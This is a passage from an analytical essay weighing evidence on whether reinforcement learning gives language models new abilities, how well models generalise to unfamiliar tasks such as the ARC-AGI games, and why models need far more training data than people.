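A less extreme version, which gives most weight to unsolved problems, raised pass@1 on olympiad problems from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at 78.5%, while an ordinary policy-gradient method lowered pass@256 to 68.7%. On a 30-problem contest, the less extreme version's pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. These figures come from one run per method. They are stronger evidence that labs can avoid the losses than that rewards can greatly expand the range of problems a model can solve.

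According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), the problems a model loses the ability to solve during reinforcement learning are mainly those that the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Most groups of eight attempts at such a problem contain few successes or none, so the correct method gets little reinforcement. Updates from easier problems also change the same weights and may make that method even rarer.

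Zhou reports that pass@256 on these problems fell by 39 points. The size of the effect is doubtful, because Zhou counts 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 overall. The direction is more believable, because in data from Suqin Yuan and colleagues, the base model had solved 120 of the 152 lost problems fewer than five times in 256 attempts.

Zhou also tried a remedy that, on problems the base model had failed in all eight trial attempts, kept the model close to its original behaviour instead of rewarding it. Averaged over three runs, this gave a pass@256 of 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. It also raised pass@1 from GRPO's 25.1% to 29.0%. If rare abilities disappear because training does nothing to preserve them, then a falling pass@256 is a flaw in the training method and little evidence of what models could learn from rewards.

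### Better steps, longer chains

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) argues that sharpening can produce new abilities. Suppose a task takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.3⁵, or about once in 400 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about one in six. The model can then do a task it almost never completed before, without having learned any new kind of step.

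Whether this counts as a new ability depends on *k*, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Training raises pass@8 from 2% to 77%, but the base model's pass@1024 was already about 92%, so by that measure the training added very little.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea with four artificial algebraic systems. In one of them, letters add like positions on a dial, so C plus B gives D. They trained models with about 3 to 12 billion weights only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The base models failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6% of those problems had a pass rate of at least 12.5%, and the average pass rate for this 22.6% was about 60%.

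Luck can't explain gains of that size, since a model with a 12.5% pass rate would have less than a one in ten million chance of failing 128 times in a row. Part of the gain might come from something other than better algebra, such as learning to present answers in the required form. Rewards started near zero even on single operations and then rose sharply, which would fit either explanation. Some models also got worse at operations they had previously done well, and the decline was more severe for Llama and Gemma models than for Qwen.

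Chaining is fairly easy in these systems, because the model only has to apply an operation to the previous result. Working out how two different skills fit together is harder. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used transformations of character strings to test whether a model that can apply *f* and *g* separately can learn, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the result of the other. They found that it can, and they count the combination as a new skill.

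Evidence from mathematics is similar. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on single problems. Accuracy was 69% against 40% for a model with 4 billion weights, and 78% against 58% for one with 30 billion.

Other experiments suggest that a model needs some examples of combining skills before reinforcement learning can help. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's performance on problems with three to five parts, but only if earlier supervised training had included two-part problems. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it had each of the separate skills it needed. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately. The models often scored over 69% on each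 skill but almost always failed on problems that required both. Their accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Practising single steps was enough when the model only had to repeat them in sequence, but it usually needed practice on combined tasks when it had to discover how skills combine. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion and adds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. A lab that trains models only on isolated exercises may therefore underestimate what reinforcement learning can teach.

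Even when models learn to combine skills, they can do so unevenly. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, including some whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. They mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and still struggled with expressions like a − (b × (c + d)), where the nesting is on the right.

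### What changes inside the model

All these studies judge a model by its answers, but two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, therefore looked at a model's internal activity. They used 13 copies of a model with a billion weights, saved at regular intervals during reinforcement learning. They inserted arithmetic mistakes into correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect from the model's activity whether a solution contained a mistake.

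The probes worked about equally well on every copy of the model. For the added-3 mistake, they scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the differences were within the margin of error. Another probe, for telling early copies from late ones, scored 0.93 when it used activity at the final answer but close to chance when it used activity at the intermediate steps. Training had changed how the model produced its answers more than how it represented mistakes in arithmetic.

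That fits the sharpening view, but the title is stronger than the experiment can support. The earliest copy of the model had already been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the experiment could not detect any change during those steps. Over the period studied, pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, which leaves little change to explain. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or by three problems out of 128. A model could also learn a new way of solving problems without representing errors any differently.

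### Longer runs and larger models

NVIDIA's ProRL, from 2025, tested whether earlier runs had stopped too soon. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* says that prolonged training could expand the range of problems a model can solve. After thousands of steps, however, the gains shrank, and the model stagnated or got worse. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall within 450 steps, so the number of steps alone can't decide the outcome, and the recipe and the choice of tasks must matter too.

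NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, increases the number of attempts per problem, which makes each group of attempts more likely to include a rare success. Yue and colleagues had earlier raised the number from 8 to 32, which helped slightly, but the trained model still did worse than its base model at large *k*.

A teacher can help a model with problems it almost never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at the limit of what a model can solve, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The result shows that this stage of training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, though some of the improvement comes from the teacher.

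The best evidence from a large model comes from *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which they trained a trillion-weight base model without human-written solutions. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a longer phase of sharpening, which would make both sides of the dispute partly right. But they also say that such a base model rarely writes out its reasoning step by step, so some of the early discovery may have been learning to do so, which would bring out abilities the model already had.

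Apart from Ring-Zero, nearly all of these experiments used open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, and most of the training was on problems with short, checkable answers. Frontier training could give different results, partly because stronger base models succeed more often on hard problems, so fewer problems fall into the range where rare methods get no reinforcement. Frontier labs also train agents that use tools and respond to what happens over many steps. Yue and colleagues suggested that such interaction might overcome the limit they had found.

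Labs can also run reinforcement learning in several rounds. Partway through training, Tang and colleagues took correct solutions from the reinforcement-learned model, trained the original base model to imitate them, and then resumed reinforcement learning from the newly trained model. A method that is rare at the start of one round can become common by the start of the next, and the model can then combine it with others. Comparing the final model only with its most recent starting point would miss most of what several rounds had added.

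A frontier lab could test this most directly by publishing pass@k for the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on problems the base model usually fails.

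## How well do models handle tasks unlike their training data?

Outsiders can seldom show that a task is unlike a frontier model's training data, because developers don't publish that data. A model may solve a strange-looking problem because its training data included thousands like it, or fail because the problem is hard rather than unfamiliar.

Researchers can try to test models on unfamiliar tasks in three ways. They can alter a known problem in a way that wouldn't trouble a person and check whether the model can still solve it. This can expose a flaw in how the model solves the problem, but it can't show that the altered version was new to the model. They can also invent a new kind of task and keep it secret, which rules out memorised answers but not training on similar tasks. Or they can train a model themselves, so that they know what is in its training data. This gives the strongest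 evidence that a task differs from that data, but researchers outside the big labs can only afford to do it with much smaller models.

Mathematical guarantees don't remove the need to test models on unfamiliar tasks. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) calculated minimum accuracies that hold with high probability for trained models, and these were within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. But the guarantees only cover new problems from the same source as the training problems. For problems from a different source, the method needs a sample with known answers, which amounts to testing the model on those problems.

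### Altered versions of known problems

Apple researchers ran the best-known test of this kind, adding irrelevant details to school word problems. In one example, quoted in The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, and a model that subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185. In 2025 the researchers reported that every model they tested did substantially worse when such details were added.

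Nearly every number matters in ordinary school problems, so a model trained on them can learn to use all the numbers it is given. The small kiwis break that pattern. The result suggests that the model has a habit suited to textbook problems, not that it can't add. Altered tests are good at exposing such habits. The Yale Review also describes a 2018 paper about a network that classified skin lesions accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. A test set with the same pattern of rulers would not have revealed the problem.

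Li, Zhang and colleagues found such habits in more recent models too, using paired questions that followed up the car-wash problem. But those questions test common sense, not arithmetic, so they don't show whether models have become better at ignoring irrelevant details in arithmetic problems, such as the size of the kiwis.

A high score on Apple's altered word problems would now be weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar tasks. Once such problems are public, labs can train on them or on others with irrelevant details, and a model can learn that word problems sometimes contain a distraction. That would be a real but narrow improvement. Researchers need a new kind of alteration for each test, and a human control group to check whether the alteration makes the problems harder for people too.

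### Puzzles invented for the test

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that nobody has seen before. In François Chollet's original 2019 version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. A hidden rule, different for every task, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and has two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the tasks assume only ideas that children typically have before the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

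ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but requires several steps of reasoning. A task takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the original, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third version.

Although the individual tasks were secret, models could still become familiar with the type of task. A lab can have a model write grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a transcript in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does, even though the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour. This shows that the model knew the format, but it doesn't show how much the model had trained on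 similar tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, therefore replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To check that two games differed, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones mostly work differently from these.

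Scores depend on how quickly a model learns. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for the level is roughly (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so a model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at human speed, would score 6.7%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. It failed most of the introductory levels or took far more actions than a person to finish them.

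By November the strongest models had almost nothing left to gain. The table gives a selection from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
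| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small score nearly the same on the grid puzzles but 70 points apart on the games, so skill at the puzzles is evidently a poor guide to skill at the games. This fits the suspicion that some models did well on the puzzles because they had trained on similar ones. But the games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles didn't test, so a model could be good at the puzzles without such training and still be bad at the games.

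### How much the set-up matters

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% when ARC Prize tested it with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the adapter produced the result. Even with the model's reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter run scored 96.7%, far above the best standard run. However, according to ARC Prize's description, the adapter contains no advice about the games. It lets the model remember its own thoughts, as a human player would. The objection is stronger against comparisons between models. Many people compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from a different set-up. With the standard set-up for both, the score rose from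 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* is another sign of how sensitive the test is to such choices. GPT-6's score in ARC Prize's results list matches the one from the adapter run, so the other scores near 100% may also have come from adapters.

### What the human baseline means

People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but a typical person does not solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from 458 members of the public who played in 90-minute sessions, and counts a game as solvable if at least two of them completed it. The 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, were played 342 times and completed in 145 of those attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. Some players might have done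 better with more time.

The standard for speed is also demanding, because it is the median number of actions taken by players who finished the level. GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, beat that standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions to learn the games even after models could finish them, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

People still cost much less than the model. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed. If testers complete 42% of games, each completed game costs about $35, roughly a tenth of the model's cost per game.

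Models had already become cheaper than paid testers on the older puzzles. In late 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 for $1.90 a task, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, while testers received $5 a task plus an attendance fee of more than $100. Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified shortly before, scored 37.6% for $2.20 a task.

Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that models reason well only in fields they know enough about. The ARC-AGI-3 games require hardly any knowledge, so models' scores on them since then are evidence against this claim, unless labs trained the models on similar games. Labs had about six months to do so between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and the release of GPT-6. ARC Prize tries to discount scores that come from special preparation, but it can't inspect labs' training data.

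One early experiment suggests that narrow preparation would not have been enough. ARC Prize hired researchers to build software that helped models with three of the public games. One such system raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game, but left it at 0% on a further game. Training on imitation games would have to be far broader than this to produce scores near 100% on the private set, and a model that learned to play any such game from very broad practice would have learned something fairly general. ARC Prize calls the result progress towards generalisation but points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

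### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

Controlled training can show how a model fails on unfamiliar tasks. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to run small programs backwards. Each program turns one string of digits into another. The model is given the program and an output, and has to find several inputs that would produce that output. For example, if the program replaces each digit with its distance from the next one, and the last digit with its distance from the first, then 20, 31 and 42 are among the inputs that produce 22.

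The model trained on 18 programs with outputs of four to six digits, and had to find two inputs each time. After reinforcement learning, it scored about 91% on six programs it hadn't seen. Pang and Wang then made the problems less like the training problems in four ways. They asked for three to six inputs, gave outputs of six to ten digits, did both at once, or used programs whose outputs differ in length from their inputs.

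The trained model could derive the digits step by step from the rules of the program, or it could guess whole strings and check them. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified the written reasoning by method and agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 samples. On familiar problems, the trained model derived the digits 85% of the time. On the three harder kinds of unfamiliar problem, it did so less than half the time, and it often kept guessing until it ran out of tokens. Guessing is impractical when there are a million possible six-digit strings. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the only change was a request for more answers, but fell to 6% on the programs that change the length.

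Reinforcement learning had taught the model a sound strategy, derivation, but the model abandoned it when the problems changed. Pang and Wang gave half of the training problems only one correct input, although this made them less like the test problems, which ask for several. The model then used derivation 92% of the time on the length-changing programs, and its accuracy rose to 25%. Across three runs, accuracy averaged 21.7% with the mixed training problems and 5.3% without them. Training on more programs of the original kind did not help.

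Pang and Wang's explanation, like Ord's argument about rewards, measures information in bits. Finding one particular string among a million takes about 20 bits of information. A step that works out one digit provides about 3.3 bits, while ruling out a single guess provides almost none. When only one input is correct, guessing is very unlikely to succeed, so the rewards favour derivation more clearly. Two further tests fit this account, as derivation became more common when Pang and Wang cut the number of tokens the model could use, and also when they added constraints that made correct inputs rarer.

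With the mixed practice, the model also settled on a strategy later. Before the model trained with the original practice wrote any reasoning, a probe could partly predict from its internal activity whether it would derive or guess. With the mixed practice, the prediction became reliable only after the model had analysed the program. The original model may therefore have been choosing its approach before it understood the problem.

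But the switch to guessing explains only part of the failure. The original model still used derivation on 48% of the length-changing problems, and its overall accuracy was 6%, so most of those derivations must have failed too. After the mixed practice, it nearly always chose the better strategy but still got three quarters of the problems wrong. The length-changing programs may also be harder. Training a model on them directly would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

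The choice of model also limits the conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27% on the familiar problems after training, while the newer Qwen3-4B reached 98% within 20 steps. Pang and Wang chose a model between these extremes because its strategy could visibly change. The experiment clearly shows that this kind of failure exists, but we can't infer from it how often frontier models fail this way.

### From mathematics to conversation and back

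Labs also want to know whether training a model in one field improves it in another, but comparisons usually change both the practice questions and the type of reward. A program checks answers in mathematics, while a reward model scores answers in conversation. The reward model is a second network that has learned from people's choices which answers they tend to prefer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the questions and the type of reward separately.

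Copies of Qwen3-4B-Base were each trained on 5,000 questions with the same algorithm. Each copy's questions were competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. The table gives results on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH500 and the harder AIME), a programming test (HumanEval) and a test of open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2), in which another model compares the answers with a reference model's.

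| Practice questions | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
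| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

On MATH500, training on chat helped almost as much as training on mathematics, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Mathematics training had a modest advantage only on the hardest mathematics problems. It also raised the programming score by 24 points, despite including almost no programming questions.

Conversation, by contrast, improved most when the model practised on open-ended requests and a reward model scored the whole answer. Changing only the reward added 4.4 points with mathematical questions but 12.7 points with questions from the web, which leave more room for one correct answer to be better than another. Training only on checkable questions would therefore leave a model much better at mathematics than at conversation, as Karpathy's argument about verifiability suggests.

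The size of that gap depends on which model marks the conversations. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Qwen2-72B as the judge, the scores fell to 21.9% for chat practice and 8.9% for mathematics practice, but their order stayed the same. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 8 billion parameters.

Such different kinds of practice produced almost the same gain in mathematics that each probably brought out abilities from pretraining. The model probably didn't learn mathematics from chat requests. Training on a thousand of them raised its MATH500 score to 76.4%, and further practice added less than three points. Yin and colleagues checked whether the base model had merely presented its answers badly, and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so the training did make its reasoning more reliable. But the pretraining data of such a model contains a great deal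 of mathematics, programming and conversation, so the experiment doesn't test whether gains in these familiar fields would spread to an unfamiliar one.

An earlier paper by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (early 2025), compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates worked examples, and reached the conclusion in its title. Yin and colleagues' supervised runs fit this conclusion, since imitating written solutions lowered the MATH500 score to 65.8%. It also lowered the score on a four-option science test to 10.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the answers were probably unusable and not just wrong. However, Pang and Wang's experiment shows that RL doesn't always generalise.

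### Open problems

The strongest evidence that models can go beyond their training data comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and no earlier proof existed to train on. In the same month, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The conjecture held that on polyhedra, flat-sided shapes in many dimensions, you can always walk along the edges from one corner to any other in a number of steps that grows fairly slowly with the number of sides. The disproof shows that some polyhedra require much longer walks, and it passed the proof checker Lean. OpenAI also credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing problems.

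Open problems rule out memorised answers better than secret puzzles do, but a new solution can still resemble the training data. Models can learn from a vast mathematical literature, and labs can give them almost unlimited practice because programs can check the answers. A long proof can be new as a whole even if each step is of a familiar kind, and the experiments on combining skills showed that reinforcement learning can make models much better at long chains of familiar steps. A checker like Lean lets a lab make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, so a model can solve a problem even if very few of its attempts succeed. Lists of successes also leave out the problems that models tried and failed to solve.

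On this view, the proofs show that models have great ability in a field they were heavily trained on. Chollet and colleagues had predicted that models would produce new results in any field where they had enough knowledge and a way to check their work. Mathematics meets both conditions, so the proofs are consistent with their account.

The best reply is that generations of experts knew the same literature and techniques but did not find the proofs. If recombining familiar steps is enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then the training distribution includes most of what mathematicians do, and staying inside it hardly limits what a model can do in mathematics. People who explain the proofs as recombination of familiar steps also need to say in advance which problems lie outside the distribution, because if they decide only after a model has succeeded, no result could count against their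 explanation.

The two explanations predict different results in other fields. If the models generalise broadly, they should also do well on unfamiliar tasks with little literature behind them. GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games is the best evidence of this so far. But the games, like mathematics, have fixed rules and a clear test of success. Models did worse than people at METR's task of grading philosophical arguments, which has neither. That fits the depth explanation better, though a single task isn't conclusive, and the grading may just be harder to learn from text.

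A lab could test generalisation within mathematics by training two copies of a model, one of them without a branch such as geometry. If that copy still solved hard geometry problems nearly as often as the other, its ability must have carried over from the rest of its training. The lab would have to remove geometry from both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would be expensive and probably incomplete.

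Mathematicians outside the labs could run a cheaper test by defining new kinds of mathematical object after a model's training has ended, some close to existing subjects and others far from them. They would write a short introduction to each and give the same problems to the model and to mathematicians equally new to the subject. If the model's results fell much faster than the people's as the subjects became less familiar, its success with famous problems would have depended a lot on the existing literature. If both fell at a similar rate, Sutskever would be wrong to claim that models generalise far worse than people, at least in mathematics.

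## How much more data do models need than people, and why?

A person has heard and read perhaps 200 million words by adulthood. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train frontier models, and estimates that models get close to a million times more data. If models really learn that much less from each example, that would help explain why they are strongest where labs can supply endless practice. But the size of the gap depends a lot on what one counts.

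### Checking the numbers

Patel assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years contain roughly 105,000 waking hours, which gives 210 million words. A word is often slightly more than one token, but the difference hardly affects the comparison. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is about 50,000 times as large, and one of 100 trillion is about 500,000 times as large, so the gap reaches about a million only at 200 trillion tokens. Developers of open models have published figures near the lower end, such as 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3.

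Patel's second example is driving, which a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. He says Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if we count the teenager's 16 years of life before that. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 333 million for Tesla.

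| What counts as the teenager's experience | Hours | Waymo's multiple | Tesla's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving practice only | 20 | 330,000 | 17 million |
| Practice and 16 years of waking life | 93,000 | 70 | 3,600 |

So Patel's range fits Tesla, but fits Waymo only if we add the billions of simulated miles it also trains on. Neither company necessarily trains on every mile its cars drive. Both also have to meet a higher standard than a new teenage driver does, because nobody would let a company release a million cars that drive like one.

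The third example is robotics. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work. An adult has already spent about 100,000 waking hours using their hands and eyes, so one to ten million hours of demonstrations is only 10 to 100 times as much experience. This ratio understates the gap because the robots still can't do what the person can.

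The language comparison has the opposite problem, because the model learns much more than the person does. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern points out that nobody alive could match the breadth of even a weak language model. If a model covers as much ground as 1,000 people with different specialities, a training set of 50 trillion tokens amounts to 50 billion per speciality, which is only 250 times one person's lifetime of words. The figure of 1,000 is just an illustration. Breadth also can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on only 200 million tokens, about one lifetime of words, falls far short of an adult even at everyday language.

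It would be fairer to compare a person and a model that have both already had an education. Patel, who also makes this comparison, says a programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but labs pay hundreds of experts to write worked examples and marking schemes for each new skill. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while GRPO can use hundreds or thousands of rollouts. Childhood and evolution can't explain this difference, because the model has already finished pretraining.

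This comparison seems to me the most important, but it has the least data behind it. Patel relies on job listings at the companies that sell such data, which show what labs buy, not the minimum a model needs. Labs may also want the work done much more dependably than a person could do it after a short course.

### Would a larger model need less data?

The human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Estimates put the largest language models at around 5 to 10 trillion weights, though the labs have not confirmed them. Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps people need less data simply because their brains are bigger.

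Patel argues that size can't make up the difference. He uses a scaling law from a 2022 DeepMind paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called Chinchilla after the model it introduced. The law predicts a model's loss *L*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from its number of weights *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from experiments, with *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

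Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a lab with a fixed budget can increase one only by cutting the other. At the best split, a 1% increase in weights gains exactly as much as the matching 1% cut in data loses, which means that

$$\frac{aA}{N^a}=\frac{bB}{D^b}$$

The size term is therefore *b*/*a*, or 0.82, times the data term, and their sum is (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ.

Now let the number of weights go to infinity. The term for size disappears, and the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, *D*′, where

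$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}}=\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^b}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{D}{D'}=\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}\approx 1.82^{3.57}\approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to 10. Even an infinitely large model would need about an eighth of the data, which would reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 6,000-fold. *A*, *B* and *E* cancel out, as does the size of the original model. The exponents do affect the result, but not enough for size to explain the gap. If *a* and *b* were equal, both would have to be about 0.064, roughly a fifth of the measured values, for an infinitely large model to need 50,000 times less data.

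The calculation assumes that the original model was compute-optimal, and many aren't. Labs often train a smaller model on more data because it is cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinchilla recipe uses about 20 tokens per weight, whereas current practice goes up to 2,000. For a model trained on 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data for its size, the same law gives a saving of about 140-fold instead of 8.5-fold. That still leaves a gap of several hundredfold, but size then explains more of the total difference than Patel's figure suggests.

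The effect could be particularly strong for self-driving cars, because the software has to run on a computer in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights stored at 4 bits each. A model that small may need a lot of driving data to make up for its size.

### Can we trust the law that far?

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models with at most about 16 billion weights, so taking *N* to infinity is a very long extrapolation. Kim and colleagues tested something close to that case by training models on 200 million tokens of web text, which matches Patel's estimate for a human childhood, with no limit on compute.

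With the usual settings, making the models larger eventually made them worse. A model with 1.4 billion weights had a higher loss than one with 600 million, probably because it was memorising its training text. Once the researchers increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, to about 30 times its usual strength, loss fell steadily with size. It fell much faster than the Chinchilla scaling law predicts, with an exponent of 1.02 instead of 0.34.

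However, a steeper curve doesn't mean that the loss ends up lower. Kim and colleagues estimated that an infinitely large model would match the usual recipe trained on 2.29 times as much data. They did better by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimated that infinitely many models of infinite size would raise that multiple to 5.17, and a real set of five 1.4-billion-weight models reached 3.75. These multiples are far below 50,000, though they aren't directly comparable to Patel's 8.5 because the baseline had already repeated its data several times.

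Averaging models also saves data in a way that the Chinchilla formula doesn't include, so its limit on the gains from size doesn't apply to better training methods. In a further experiment on mathematical text, eight averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% across three tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion scored 39.2%. Some of that gain came from better settings, since the single model used the defaults.

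Labs had little reason to look for such savings while new text was plentiful. That is changing because compute for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only about 3%. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts that models can train on the same text up to four times and learn almost as much as they would from new text, but the benefit of further repetition fades quickly. The paper also describes Slowrun, a benchmark that gives researchers 100 million tokens and practically unlimited compute. One method that combines many models has since reached about 13-fold data efficiency there.

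There is some evidence that the 2022 constants are out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in compute. Without knowing how large the models were and how much data they used, nobody outside the company can say whether the models learn more from each token or were just trained on more tokens.

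However, work on this problem so far doesn't suggest that labs have made models learn much more efficiently in the last few years. Patel reports in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better models improved it only 3.7-fold. Those experiments used small training runs and fairly easy tests, so the ratio might differ at the frontier.

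### Is loss the right thing to compare?

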